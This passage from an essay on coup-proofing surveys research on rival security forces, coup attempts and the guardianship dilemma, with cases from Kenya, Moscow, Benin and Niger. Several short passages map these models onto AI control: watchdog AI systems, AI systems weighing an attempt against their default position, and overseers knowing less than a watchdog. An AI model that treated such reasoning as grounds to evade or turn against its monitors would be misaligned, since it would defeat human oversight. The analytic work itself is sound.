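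The average estimate was that one additional force of equal size changed the chance of a coup attempt in a given month by about 0.001 percentage points, when the average chance was around 1 percent. But the typical margin of error was roughly 0.14 percentage points either way, so the test could easily have missed an effect large enough to prevent a tenth of all attempts. Gassebner and colleagues warn that failing their test does not show that a variable has no influence.

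They also tested each variable only as a straight line or a logarithm, so the null result is compatible with the U-shape. When a straight line is fitted to a U, the fall on one side and the rise on the other can cancel out. For example, if the yearly risk were 6 percent with one force, 3 percent with two and 6 percent with three, and equal numbers of countries had each arrangement, the best-fitting straight line would be flat.

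When they instead compared each country with itself at different times, the average estimate was slightly positive, meaning there were more coup attempts when the effective number was higher. About a quarter of the estimates were significant, though not necessarily all in the same direction. The score of 0.62 was still far from passing. This comparison is closer to De Bruin's because it depends on changes in a country's forces. It does not support deterrence, and at most it faintly suggests that rival forces provoke coup attempts.

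The other military variables also failed both versions of the test, while slow economic growth passed both. This contradicts Powell's claim that the army's characteristics matter far more than the economy.

| | Countries and years | Measure of rival forces | Coup attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell | Global, 1961–2000 | Effective number; presence of paramilitaries | No clear change with the number; fewer with paramilitaries |
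| Böhmelt and Pilster | 1975–1999 | Effective number | Fewest with about two equal forces |
| De Bruin | 110 countries, 1960–2010 | Separate command and location | No fewer overall; more in the year after a new force |
| Gassebner and colleagues | 164 countries, 1952–2011 | Effective number | No robust relationship |

### Risk per year and risk per ruler

Holger Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing* finds that coups in the Middle East and North Africa became less frequent between 1950 and 2013, but that an incumbent's risk of being overthrown by one while in office stayed the same, even in governments that had protected themselves against coups. The evidence for coup-proofing should be strongest in the Middle East, since all of Quinlivan's examples come from there.

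These findings can both be true if rulers last longer. Suppose every ruler has a one-in-three chance of eventually losing power in a coup. Over fifty years, a country with ten rulers would have about three successful coups on average, while a country with two rulers would have fewer than one. The second country's risk per year is five times lower, even though its risk per ruler is the same.

Albrecht accepts that sophisticated coup-proofing keeps rulers in office longer and ends runs of successive coups, but he disputes that it makes officers less inclined to attempt a coup. He finds that plotters move either soon after a new ruler takes over or after a very long reign, when the incumbent has become a lame duck. If he is right, rival forces may lead officers to delay an attempt rather than abandon it.

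His findings cover coup-proofing in general, so the longer reigns may be due as much to money, kinship or purges as to rival forces. His result about risk per ruler concerns rulers who fell, and how many fall depends on both how many coups are attempted and how many succeed.

### Why a new force can provoke an attempt

A counterweight can make army officers less loyal. A new guard may take recruits and money that would have gone to the army, and its commanders may overtake army officers in rank and influence. Officers may also see it as a sign that the ruler no longer trusts them and that purges will follow. De Bruin argues that this resentment can provoke new coup attempts even though the counterweight makes them harder to carry out.

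Gassebner and colleagues set out the plotters' decision in a form that makes the problem clear. Plotters should act if

p × B + (1 − p) × C > S

where p is the chance of success, B is the value of success, C is the value of failure (normally negative), and S is the value of leaving things as they are. A working counterweight reduces p, which discourages an attempt. Resentment reduces S, which encourages one. S has the same role as U(default) in the inequality that Clymer and colleagues use for AI systems, so in principle a new watchdog could have the same double effect on an AI system that it made worse off.

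Timing matters because a ruler can announce a guard long before he can build one. Suppose a group of officers values a successful coup at 10, a failed one at −10 and the status quo at 0, and has a 45 percent chance of success. A coup is worth −1 to them on average, so they stay loyal. The ruler then begins to form a guard that will be ready in a year. Once it is ready, the officers' chance of success will fall to 25 percent, which makes a coup worth −5, and staying loyal will be worth −2 because their position will be weaker. They therefore do better by attempting a coup before the guard is ready.

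If the officers wait, a coup will be worth −5 to them, which is worse than the −2 they get by accepting their new position. But a coup now is still worth −1, so the guard provokes an attempt this year that they would not otherwise have made. If the guard had appeared fully formed overnight, they would have resented it but not attempted a coup.

The example depends on both the loss of position and the delay. If the officers expected to lose nothing, they would stay loyal throughout. This suggests a ruler could reduce the danger by compensating the army or by forming the guard quickly and quietly. He would still have to reveal the guard eventually for it to deter anyone.

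It also predicts that attempts will become rarer once the guard is ready. De Bruin finds the increase in attempts in the first year but no overall reduction. Perhaps the resentment lasts, or perhaps rulers with counterweights would otherwise have faced more attempts than other rulers.

### Ghana, Mali, Sierra Leone and Cuba

De Bruin looks more closely at provocation by comparing four rulers who created new counterweights. Kwame Nkrumah built up a presidential guard in Ghana between 1960 and 1966, and Modibo Keita built up a popular militia in Mali between 1960 and 1968. Coups overthrew both. De Bruin also follows Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone from 1968 to 1974 and Fidel Castro in Cuba from 1959 to 1965. They created paramilitary police instead, and both stayed in power.

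She takes the comparison to suggest that some kinds of force cause more resentment than others, which is plausible. An army officer may regard policing as a lesser job and be content to leave it to others. A militia is harder to ignore, because it arms civilians and challenges the army's claim to be the nation's fighting force. A presidential guard may be small, but it can take the best equipment and the posts closest to the president.

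The statistical evidence only partly fits this story. The Strategy Bridge reports that when De Bruin divides her data by type of force, new militias and new intelligence services are followed by a higher risk of a coup attempt in the next year. New militarized police forces and presidential guards have no significant relationship with that risk. The results for militias and police match Mali, Sierra Leone and Cuba. But Ghana's new force was a presidential guard, and if guards do not usually provoke coups, Nkrumah's fall needs some other explanation.

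Dividing the data also leaves fewer new forces of each type, which makes real effects easier to miss. A statistically significant result for militias and an insignificant one for guards do not show that militias provoke more coup attempts than guards do, because the two estimates might be close.

The result for intelligence services is more surprising. If officers resent a rival force for taking soldiers and weapons from the army, an agency that mainly watches people should cause less trouble than a militia, because it takes fewer of both. But officers may dislike being watched more than they dislike having a rival. Plotters who could have waited for months in an unwatched army may also have to act at once when a new agency starts asking questions. Another possible explanation is that rulers set up intelligence services when they already suspect a plot. Of the types of rival force, intelligence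 services most resemble the AI watchdogs in Clymer's proposal.

The four rulers differed in more than their choice of force. Castro, for instance, had come to power by defeating the old army, and his own rebel commanders led the new one. Those commanders had less reason than Ghana's career officers to see a new police force as a threat. Four countries are too few to separate the effect of the type of force from the effects of such differences.

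### Danger as the cause of the guard

The same doubt applies to De Bruin's main finding about provocation. A ruler who hears rumours of a coup may form a guard, and the coup may then take place as planned. The guard would precede the attempt without causing it. De Bruin concedes in the book that her evidence cannot rule this out.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Of 200 rulers, 100 are in danger, with a 10 percent chance of a coup attempt each year, and 100 are fairly safe, with a 2 percent chance. Sixty of the endangered rulers and ten of the safe ones form guards. If the guards have no effect, rulers with guards will face attempts at a rate of 8.9 percent a year and those without at 4.5 percent, so the guards will seem to double the risk.

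Now suppose that the guards prevent half of all attempts. The rate for guarded rulers falls to 4.4 percent, almost the same as for unguarded rulers. A researcher who did not know which rulers had been in danger would wrongly conclude that the guards deterred no one. This could in principle explain why De Bruin found no fewer attempts.

Controls reduce the problem, but they can only account for dangers that researchers can measure. The data include a country's income and past coups, but not what informers tell its ruler. Gassebner and colleagues find that purges are among the few variables reliably associated with more coup attempts, but this result is hard to interpret for the same reason. Purges may anger people into plotting, or rulers may purge because people are already plotting.

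Whether the bias runs in this direction depends on when rulers build counterweights. Most scholars have assumed that they do so when the risk of a coup is high. Sudduth (2017), in *Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival*, questions that assumption, with good reason. A ruler whose officers are close to acting has the most to lose by provoking them. He might do better to leave the army alone, or even pay it more, and wait for a safer moment to build a counterweight.

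If rulers wait for safer moments, the bias is reversed. New guards would mostly appear when an attempt was unlikely, so the increase in coup attempts that De Bruin finds in the following year would be harder to attribute to existing danger. That increase might even understate how much a guard formed at a random time would provoke an attempt.

*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in November 2025, examines how dictators manage to counterbalance when the army might retaliate, and finds that they do more of it after a failed coup. The study uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in counterbalancing after failed coups with the change over the same period in autocracies that had none. This removes lasting differences between the countries but assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed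 similar paths. The effect is statistically significant but moderate, so failed coups account for only some new counterweights.

A ruler may be in more or less danger after a failed coup. The attempt shows that some officers were willing to act, and Gassebner and colleagues find in their regional comparisons that countries with a previous coup attempt have a monthly coup risk about 1.3 percentage points higher than others, a difference larger than the average risk in their whole sample. But a failed coup also exposes the plotters, and a ruler who has just arrested them may have less to fear from the army for a while. Guards formed after failed coups could therefore make counterbalancing look more provocative than it is if the danger has risen, or less provocative if it has fallen.

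Researchers could better judge whether creating a guard provokes coup attempts by finding out when plots began. If officers were already recruiting for a plot before anyone proposed a guard, the guard did not provoke the plot, though it may have hurried it. Memoirs and trial records sometimes contain these dates. Researchers could also study forces that rulers created for reasons unrelated to coups.

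Militarized police are the least likely of these forces to be created out of fear of a coup, because many governments want them to deal with riots or bandits. De Bruin finds that new police forces are not followed by significantly more coup attempts. This could be because police cause little resentment. It could also be because no new force provokes coups, and militias and intelligence services only appear to do so because rulers create them when they already fear one. Comparing types of force therefore cannot settle whether De Bruin is right that resentment explains the coup attempts.

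Sierra Leone is ambiguous in the same way. It is one of De Bruin's two successes, but the article on failed coups also uses it, with Turkey, as one of its two examples. Stevens survived a coup attempt in 1971. His paramilitary police may have caused little trouble because they were police, or because he built them up after the officers most likely to object had already tried to remove him and failed.

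## Whether rival forces defeat coups, and how

If rival forces do not deter a coup attempt, they have to defeat it, and De Bruin's evidence is more encouraging on this point. *Preventing Coups d'état* finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance, and her 2020 book finds the same. "In many respects, counterbalancing works," she says in the Hamilton College interview *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*.

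Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* lists 491 attempts, of which 245, about half, succeeded. The success rate varies widely by country. For example, nine of 13 attempts succeeded in Haiti, and none of 13 did in Venezuela. A lower success rate against counterbalanced rulers might therefore be due to other differences between countries.

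Differences in army strength seem unlikely to explain De Bruin's finding that counterweights go with failed coups. They could explain it only if weak armies were both easier for rulers to build a rival to and worse at coups. According to The Strategy Bridge, she found that military strength was only weakly correlated with counterbalancing and with coup success.

Desperation is harder to rule out. The officers in the earlier example valued success at 10, failure at −10 and the status quo at 0, so they would attempt a coup only if their chance of success was above 50 percent. If a new guard lowered the value of the status quo to −2, they would attempt one at any chance above 40 percent. Resentful officers would then attempt coups they would once have thought too risky, so a larger share of coups would fail even if the guard never fought.

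De Bruin's comparison could instead understate how much a guard helps, because officers who face one may wait for an unusually good opportunity. The attempts in her data would then be the ones that looked winnable despite the guard.

The result may also depend on her measure of counterweights, because Böhmelt and Pilster's U-shape did not extend to outcomes.

### Why most officers wait

To choose between these explanations, we need to know what soldiers do once a coup attempt has begun. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied this in *Seizing Power* (2014). Most of the officers he interviewed said they chose the side that seemed more likely to win, for their own sake and their soldiers', and that their political beliefs had little to do with it. This account is easier to believe because it doesn't flatter them. Singh also examined the known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000. According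 to a review in War on the Rocks, he found that neither military strength, as in a battle, nor officers' political preferences, as in an election, adequately explained them.

Singh concludes that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose. An officer wants to be on the side that most other officers will join, because the winners may imprison or shoot the losers. Waiting is often safest because he has to decide while the outcome is still hard to judge, a difficulty that The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* puts at the centre of Singh's book.

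The plotters therefore try to make their victory look settled, which Singh calls "making a fact". Australian Outlook describes them bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined the coup. If enough officers believe this, most of the army does join.

This helps explain why plotters care so much about radio stations. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh draws on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If plotters telephoned twenty barracks separately, each commander would hear the claim of victory but would not know whether the others had. A broadcast reaches them all at once, and each knows that the others are probably listening.

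It also helps explain why, in Singh's data, coups led by high-ranking officers succeed more often. A general can call other commanders to a meeting or give them orders, while a sergeant who announces on the radio that he speaks for the army has to persuade them that someone senior supports him.

### Moscow, August 1991

The August 1991 coup attempt in the Soviet Union, one of the cases in Singh's book, failed despite its leaders' high rank. Eight senior officials declared themselves the State Committee for the State of Emergency. They included Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, and Gennady Yanayev, the vice president, who presented their plans at a press conference in Moscow on 19 August. The group confined President Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea, where he was on holiday.

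The coup committee left Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, free. Siegelbaum's *The August Coup* calls his resistance "demonstrative", and in Singh's account it mattered because it was visible. As long as Yeltsin could defy the committee in the middle of Moscow, any officer could see that it did not control the capital and could assume that other officers saw this too. By the evening of 22 August, Gorbachev was back in Moscow and holding a press conference.

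Sebestyen (2026), in *The botched coup that presaged the end of the Soviet Union*, attributes the failure more simply to the army's refusal to fire on protesters. The two explanations are compatible, but they imply different outcomes if the committee had looked stronger. The soldiers in Moscow probably included some who refused out of conscience and would have done so regardless. Others were probably afraid of killing civilians for a government that might fall within days, and they might have obeyed a committee that looked stronger.

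In 1991 the Soviet state had many armed forces outside the army's command, including the KGB's own troops, but the head of the KGB was leading the coup. The plotters failed because they could not convince others that the coup was certain to succeed, and they might have failed for the same reason if the KGB had never had any troops.

### Two ways a rival force could help

De Bruin compares two ways in which counterweights might make coups fail.

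One way rival forces defeat coups is by making plotting harder to coordinate. Commanders in a unified army meet all the time, so a few of them can plan a coup without arousing suspicion. The commanders of a presidential guard and an army division rarely meet. Plotters who cannot sound out the guard in private may have to announce the coup and hope that the guard will declare its support. By contrast, De Bruin points out that plotters who have coordinated well in advance may be able to just announce that they have taken power, without moving any troops.

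The second is that counterweights contain people with a reason to resist. A new ruler has good reason to disband or demote a guard that served the old one, because the old ruler might use it to fight his way back. The plotters can promise to leave the guard alone, but its officers know that the plotters will have less reason to keep the promise once they have won. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. It gives the guard a stake in the old ruler's survival even if nobody in it likes him.

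De Bruin traced sixteen coup attempts, twelve failed and four successful, to find out which mechanism matters more. She found that the commitment problem, including the threat of resistance, was much more prominent than coordination problems. She concludes that counterbalancing works mainly because it leads some soldiers to resist.

This evidence is good, but it captures resistance better than failures of coordination. Resistance happens in the open during an attempt, where journalists and historians can record it, while coordination often fails before an attempt begins. If an army colonel wants to approach the commander of the guard but loses his nerve, there is no attempt to study. The sixteen attempts can show why coups failed once they had started, but not how many plots ended because nobody dared to recruit the guard.

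If many plots had ended that way, however, rulers with rival forces should have faced fewer coup attempts, and De Bruin found that they did not. Rival forces do little to deter plotters but have a reason to fight back once a coup begins, so her two results fit together reasonably well. Rulers in danger may be more likely to create rival forces, which would distort the comparison of attempts, so this evidence supports her view of the mechanism but doesn't prove it.

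### When resistance is worth the risk

Jerg Gutmann, who worked on the extreme bounds tests, wrote in a review of De Bruin's book that he would have liked a more game-theoretic treatment. A small example with invented numbers shows what one might look like.

An officer hears on the radio that a coup has begun, and he has to decide whether to resist or stand aside. If he resists and the coup fails, the grateful ruler rewards him, which is worth 2. If he resists and the coup succeeds, he goes to prison or worse, which is worth −10. Standing aside is worth 0 either way. If q is the chance that the coup succeeds, resisting is worth

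2 × (1 − q) − 10 × q = 2 − 12q

This is above 0 only if q is below 1/6, so an ordinary officer will resist only a coup that he thinks is very likely to fail.

Now suppose that he belongs to a guard that the plotters will disband if they win. Standing aside then costs him 6 if the coup succeeds, so its expected value is −6q. He should resist if 2 − 12q is greater than −6q, which is true whenever q is below 1/3. The threat to his force has doubled the risk he is willing to take. The effect grows quickly as the threat gets worse:

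| Value of standing aside if the coup succeeds | He resists if the coup's chance is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 |
| −6 | 1/3 |
| −9 | 2/3 |
| −10 | 1 (any coup that might still fail) |

In the last row, he expects the plotters to treat him just as badly whether he fights them or not, so he has nothing to lose by fighting.

The guard's resistance can also change what other officers do. Suppose everyone thinks a coup has a 30 percent chance of success, and at those odds the guard will resist but ordinary officers won't. Once the guard starts to fight, the coup's chance might fall to 15 percent, and ordinary officers would then find it worthwhile to resist too. Without the guard, they would all have stood aside, and the coup's chance would have stayed at 30 percent or risen as time passed without resistance.

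This is also how De Bruin's account fits with Singh's. The guard needs a reason to resist, but it also has to act before the coup looks settled. If a broadcast convinces everyone that the coup has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, a guard with a threshold of 1/3 will stand aside with all the others.

The calculation so far assumes that the officer's choice doesn't affect whether the coup succeeds, but a guard at the palace gate may affect it a great deal. If the guard's resistance would cut the coup's chance of success from 40 percent to 20 percent, resisting is worth −0.4 and standing aside is worth −2.4, so the guard should fight even though 40 percent is above its usual threshold. An army officer whose unit could make the same difference, but who had nothing to lose from a change of government, would still do better to stand aside, because standing aside is worth 0 and resisting is worth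 −0.4. A counterweight is supposed to have both the position to affect the outcome and a motive to resist.

Whether a guard resists also depends on the reward. If the reward fell from 2 to 0, the guard with the threshold of 1/3 would not resist, whatever the odds, unless its own resistance could change the outcome.

### Keeping the ruler out of reach

A presidential guard can also help more directly, by stopping plotters from capturing the ruler. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) presents data on what happened to leaders during coups between 1950 and 2017. Coups were significantly more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader, and plotters were less likely to capture leaders who already had a presidential guard set up as a counterweight.

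Matthews illustrates the difference with South Vietnam and Mali. In November 1960 rebel troops in Saigon closed the airport, took the army headquarters and the broadcasting stations, and attacked President Ngo Dinh Diem's palace. His guard kept them out with gunfire. Diem's staff appealed to two infantry divisions outside the city, whose loyal officers came and surrounded the rebels. In Mali in 2020, soldiers captured President Ibrahim Boubacar Keita, who was unprotected, and had him resign on national television. Officers of Mali's National Guard protected foreign embassies but did not otherwise intervene.

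In both countries, waiting officers learned which side was winning from what happened to the leader. If a president is still giving orders, that is evidence that the coup has not succeeded. If he resigns on television with soldiers around him, that is strong evidence that it has.

Capture itself may have a smaller effect than the association suggests. Plotters find it easier to seize a leader whom most of the army has already abandoned, so some of these captures may have been signs of a coup that was going to succeed anyway. The result for presidential guards has a similar weakness, because a ruler who can afford a good guard may have other advantages. But the Saigon case is hard to explain this way, because the rebels held most of their targets in the city and the palace guard gave the loyal divisions the time they needed.

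### Kenya, 1982

De Bruin's detailed cases include the attempt to overthrow President Daniel arap Moi of Kenya. Moi had a counterweight in the General Service Unit, a paramilitary wing of the police headquartered on the outskirts of Nairobi.

According to Charles Hornsby's chronology, non-commissioned officers of the Kenya Air Force rebelled at about two in the morning on 1 August 1982. They took three air bases, then the international airport, the post office and the Voice of Kenya, the state broadcaster. Most of the army was in the north on exercises. At 6.30 the rebels said on the radio that corruption and tribalism had made life almost intolerable. Their leader, Hezekiah Ochuka, held the second-lowest rank in the Kenyan military.

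They had chosen their moment well and taken the right building, and they had potential allies. UCDP's *Kenya*, an entry in the Uppsala conflict database, cites a report that at least two coups were in an advanced stage of planning by that day, with support far beyond the air force. But the other plotters did not come forward in time to help. Singh's theory offers a plausible reason, since a private on the radio was unlikely to convince a colonel that the outcome was settled.

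The rebels held the station for four hours, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Kenya clears up after failed coup by Air Force* reported that week. Loyal troops then took it back. Major General Mahamoud Mohamed, Major Humphrey Njoroge and Colonel Tom Wanambisi played leading parts in that operation, according to allAfrica. All three were from the army. The Citizen's *Secrets of 1982 coup that shook Kenya* reports that army helicopter pilots also took part, with a mission to bomb the air base at Eastleigh.

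The General Service Unit's role is harder to establish. Military Wiki's *1982 Kenyan coup d'état attempt* lists it among the forces that put down the revolt under Mohamed's command. The Christian Science Monitor reported at the time that rebel planes had bombed the unit's headquarters and killed an unknown number of people. If so, the rebels thought the unit dangerous enough to attack early. But Military Wiki describes a different raid, in which rebels ordered pilots at gunpoint to bomb State House, but the pilots dropped their bombs over the forests of Mount Kenya instead. The newspaper's early information was unreliable in other ways too, since it repeated a government claim that the rebel leader was a colonel.

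The Kenyan case therefore supports De Bruin's general point better than it supports counterweights in particular. Some soldiers did resist quickly, but much of the resistance seems to have come from the regular army. Ordinary rivalry between the services, which a ruler can have without building a separate force, may have helped. The Citizen describes air force men who normally had little regard for their army counterparts.

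The aftermath shows that the stakes in the officer's example are realistic. Within days the authorities had about 2,000 of the air force's 2,500 men in custody, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Most of Kenyan Air Force arrested in coup attempt*. On 21 August the government disbanded the service and replaced it with a new one, as Daily Nation's *How the Kenya Air Force fought back* recounts. The government abolished the losing plotters' own service, but the officers of a guard could easily imagine the same happening to them after a successful coup. The rewards for loyalty could be small. Wanambisi received no formal recognition for his part in retaking the station.

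### Morocco and Panama

According to The Strategy Bridge, the other cases in which De Bruin finds that counterbalancing affected the result are King Hassan II's Morocco and Manuel Noriega's Panama. Army cadets attacked one of Hassan's palaces in 1971, and air force pilots attacked his plane in 1972, but he survived both times. In Panama in October 1989, rebel officers trapped Noriega in his headquarters, but loyal units arrived within hours and rescued him.

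Panama is an exception to the pattern Matthews finds. The rebels captured the ruler but still lost, because they did not persuade the rest of the armed forces that his capture had decided the outcome.

### Benin, December 2025

De Bruin's data end in 2010. A more recent coup attempt, in the West African state of Benin, is a chance to see whether the same things happen outside that data.

The rebels were themselves from an elite force. Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri had recently taken command of the special forces group in Benin's National Guard. According to *2025 Beninese coup attempt*, soldiers left the guard's camp at Togbin and reached the home of General Bertin Bada, the director of the president's military cabinet, at about 2:10 a.m. on 7 December. Bada escaped, but the soldiers fatally wounded his wife. They then went to the home of Abou Issa, the army's chief of staff, who resisted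 the first group sent to abduct him. They eventually captured him and held him until Monday 8 December, according to Gulf News.

This was a sensible plan on Singh's account, because with the senior commanders captive, nobody could tell the rest of the army to resist. But when the rebels attacked President Patrice Talon's residence at about three o'clock, the Republican Guard drove them off. The rebels reached the state broadcaster and announced that they had removed Talon, but loyal troops then pushed them out. They retreated to Togbin, where the loyalists surrounded them.

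RANE's *Benin's Foiled Coup Signals Strengthening Franco-Nigerian Coordination in West Africa* (2025) concludes that most of Benin's security forces seem to have stayed loyal. The Republican Guard fought the coup, as De Bruin's theory expects of a counterweight, but its motives are less certain. Its soldiers may have feared for their positions under Tigri. They may also have fought because they came under fire at 3 a.m.

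Foreign help complicates the case. Talon asked Nigeria for assistance, and Nigeria sent jets and then troops. African Business' *Nigeria flexes muscles with Benin coup intervention* (2025) calls this the first military intervention to stop a coup under a 1999 protocol of the regional bloc ECOWAS. The head of the Republican Guard told the news agency AFP that French special forces also gave support, and International IDEA's *Benin* (2025) mentions French help with intelligence.

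Accounts differ on how much Nigeria's help mattered. In the AFP report carried by SpaceWar, Benin's foreign minister, Olushegun Adjadi Bakari, says that the coup "was already a failure" when his government called for help, because its own forces had pushed the rebels back. The Jamestown Foundation's *Benin Coup Plot Tests Cross-Border Counterterrorism Readiness* gives Nigeria more credit, arguing that its air support kept the plotters from taking the main airport and other important sites.

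Both governments had reasons to shape the story, since Benin's would like to appear able to defend itself and Nigeria's would like to appear indispensable. Yet the Nigerian version partly agrees with Bakari's. Premium Times' *Inside Details of Nigeria's Military Operation That Foiled Coup in Benin Republic* (2025) quotes the Nigerian president's spokesman as saying that Benin wanted help to dislodge the plotters from the television station and from a camp where they had regrouped. The regrouping implies that they had already lost the palace, but the mention of the television station suggests that they still held the station, or that Benin's government thought they did, when it asked for help.

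Most likely, the Republican Guard kept Talon free, perhaps with some French help, and Nigeria then made the rebels' defeat quicker and more certain. Besides destroying armour, Nigeria's jets probably showed any officer in Cotonou who was still waiting to see who would win that the rebels would lose.

Talon also had to be free to ask for that help. Other rulers should not count on getting it, because ECOWAS had let several coups in the region pass in the previous five years (AFP, *Why west African troops overturned Benin's coup but watched others pass by*, 2025). A guard that can hold a palace until neighbouring countries send troops is much less useful if none are coming.

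### Attempts multiplied by success

Whether a counterweight makes a ruler safer depends on how many coups are attempted and what share succeed. The following example uses invented numbers for a group of similar countries to show how the two combine over ten years.

| | Attempts | Chance of success | Successful coups | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counterweights | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
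| Counterweights that provoke nobody | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| Counterweights that provoke more attempts | 15 | 30% | 4.5 | 10.5 |

In the third row, provocation cancels most of the benefit. It would cancel all of it if attempts rose by two thirds, to nearly 17. Failed attempts also more than double in the third row, and these can do a good deal of harm. De Bruin gives the example of Turkey, where President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used the failed coup of 2016 to purge the army and the public service, arrest opponents and close media organisations.

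The third row assumes that the extra attempts continue for all ten years, but De Bruin finds the increase in the year after a ruler creates a new force. If there were normally one attempt a year, and half again as many in the first year only, there would be 10.5 attempts over the ten years. At a 30 percent chance of success, about 3.2 would succeed. If first-year attempts still had the old 50 percent chance, because officers acted before the guard was ready, the total would rise to about 3.5. On these numbers, counterweights prevent about three in ten of the coups that would otherwise succeed, and much of the remaining danger comes while rulers are still building them.

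## When the guards themselves turn

All of these benefits depend on the counterweight fighting for the ruler. But a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. In Benin, for example, the rebels came from one guard force and the troops who saved the president came from another. Centuries earlier, Machiavelli warned in *The Prince* that a capable mercenary captain may oppress his employer, while an incapable one will ruin him by losing.

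### Leading, joining and standing aside

A counterweight can fail by leading a coup, by joining one that others began, or by standing aside while others carry one out.

On 26 July 2023, soldiers of Niger's presidential guard led a coup, confining President Mohamed Bazoum to his residence. The guard had fought off another coup attempt in March 2021, two days before Bazoum took office. Bazoum was reportedly planning to replace its commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who had led it since 2011. The presidency announced that the army and the National Guard were ready to attack the guardsmen if they did not back down, but no attack came. The next day the army command endorsed the coup, saying it wanted to avoid fighting between the forces.

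Five weeks later General Brice Oligui Nguema, the commander of Gabon's Republican Guard and reportedly a cousin of President Ali Bongo, removed Bongo just after officials had declared him re-elected. Matthews found that coups succeed more often when the plotters capture the leader. Both guards had their president within reach from the start, an advantage that presidential guards have over army plotters.

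Iraq's Republican Guard joined a coup in July 1968. Plotters from the Baath Party won over its commander, Ibrahim al-Daud, and overthrew President Abdul Rahman Arif without a serious fight. Daud became defence minister, but the Baathists removed him within two weeks. The commitment problem De Bruin describes gave Daud reason to distrust the plotters' promises, but some guards evidently trust such promises anyway.

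Standing aside is easier to see in uprisings than in coups. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, contrasts two Tunisian presidents. Habib Bourguiba funded his army well, and although it resented helping put down unrest in 1978 and 1984, there were no reports of insubordination. His successor, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, kept the army small and poor. When mass protests broke out against him, the units with the least training and equipment for crowd control changed sides first. Other forces then joined them or stayed idle, and Ben Ali fell in January 2011.

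Dworschak points out that changing sides in an uprising takes much less coordination than a coup, and that individual soldiers can do it. Standing aside takes even less, so a ruler's informers may have no plot to discover. It is also hard to interpret during the uprising itself, because soldiers who stay in barracks may have abandoned the ruler or may only be protesting against their own commanders.

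### How an enemy can keep a guard loyal

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that the usual statement of the problem overlooks the fact that a general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies, and will soon lose power if he cannot beat them.

Their model has two players, a ruler and a general. The ruler first chooses the general's social group, competence and resources. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Finally, whoever is left has to fight a threat from outside the government, such as a foreign army or a rebellion.

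Let s be the strength of the general's force, which is his competence multiplied by his resources. The ruler's own defences have a strength of 1 and the outside threat has a strength of T. The general's force beats the ruler's defences with probability s/(s + 1) and the outside threat with probability s/(s + T). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth b, and defeat is worth 0. A coup attempt costs him c. His two choices are then worth

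loyalty: b × s/(s + T)

coup: s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − c

Loyalty is worth at least as much as a coup if

T ≥ (s/c) × [s/(s + 1) − (b + c)]

A large enough threat therefore keeps the general loyal, but a stronger general requires a larger threat. In their graphs, McMahon and Slantchev set b at 0.25 and c at 0.3. With those values, a force of strength 4 stays loyal if the threat, T, is at least 3.3. Loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup 0.10 when T is 4, compared with 0.20 and 0.34 when T is 1.

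If the ruler and the general both know T, the model predicts no coups. The ruler can work out how strong the general can safely be and allow no more strength than that. This prevents coups but may leave the force too weak to meet the outside threat properly.

Coups occur in the model when only the general knows how large the threat is. With the same values of b and c, for example, a coup can occur if the threat T is either 1 or 4 and only the general knows which.

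| Strength the ruler allows | Threat is small (T = 1) | Threat is large (T = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.19 | General is loyal and wins 69% of the time | General is loyal and wins 35% of the time |
| 4 | General attempts a coup, which has an 80% chance of overthrowing the ruler | General is loyal and wins 50% of the time |

A ruler who is fairly sure the threat is small will choose the weaker force, and may lose if the enemy proves large. A ruler who is fairly sure the threat is large will choose a force close to the stronger one, and faces a coup if the threat proves small. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups come from the ruler and the general having different beliefs about the threat, rather than from the threat itself.

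They concede that such disagreement is hard to measure. They suggest using how long a country has been at peace as a rough substitute, since a war shows everyone how serious the enemy is. Their model would then predict the most coups after a long peace and the fewest during a long war. They cite a study by Piplani and Talmadge, which finds that coups are less likely in wartime. But soldiers at the front also have fewer opportunities to seize the capital, so this finding is weak evidence that beliefs are the cause.

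McMahon and Slantchev's model also leaves out disloyal guards. It counts paramilitary units and militias among the ruler's own defences, which have a fixed strength and never turn against the ruler. To apply the model to a presidential guard, we can treat the guard as the general and the army as the threat it would face after seizing the palace. A strong and hostile army should then keep the guard loyal, and the guard should be most dangerous when it knows the army won't fight.

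Niger fits this reading quite well, though it is unclear how much Tchiani knew beforehand about what the army would do. The reported plan to replace him also matters, because if b falls from 0.25 to 0 in the example above, the threat needed to keep a force of strength 4 loyal doubles from 3.3 to 6.7.

People who rely on an AI watchdog could easily be in the position of the uninformed ruler. The watchdog might know much more than they do about how dangerous the other AI systems are, and they would have to decide how much access to give the watchdog before finding out themselves.

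### A guard that can let the ruler fall

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler always hires the most competent general available, because the ruler must pay for resources but not for competence. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that dictators have good reason to be wary of competent armies, which often survive a change of government intact and so may not need to save the ruler.

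In Paine's model, the ruler first chooses between a competent military and a "personalist" one, which is less capable but more dependent on the ruler. The military can then stay loyal, attempt a coup, or defect by failing to fend off a popular uprising or rebellion. The ruler does not know in advance exactly how much the military will value keeping him in power.

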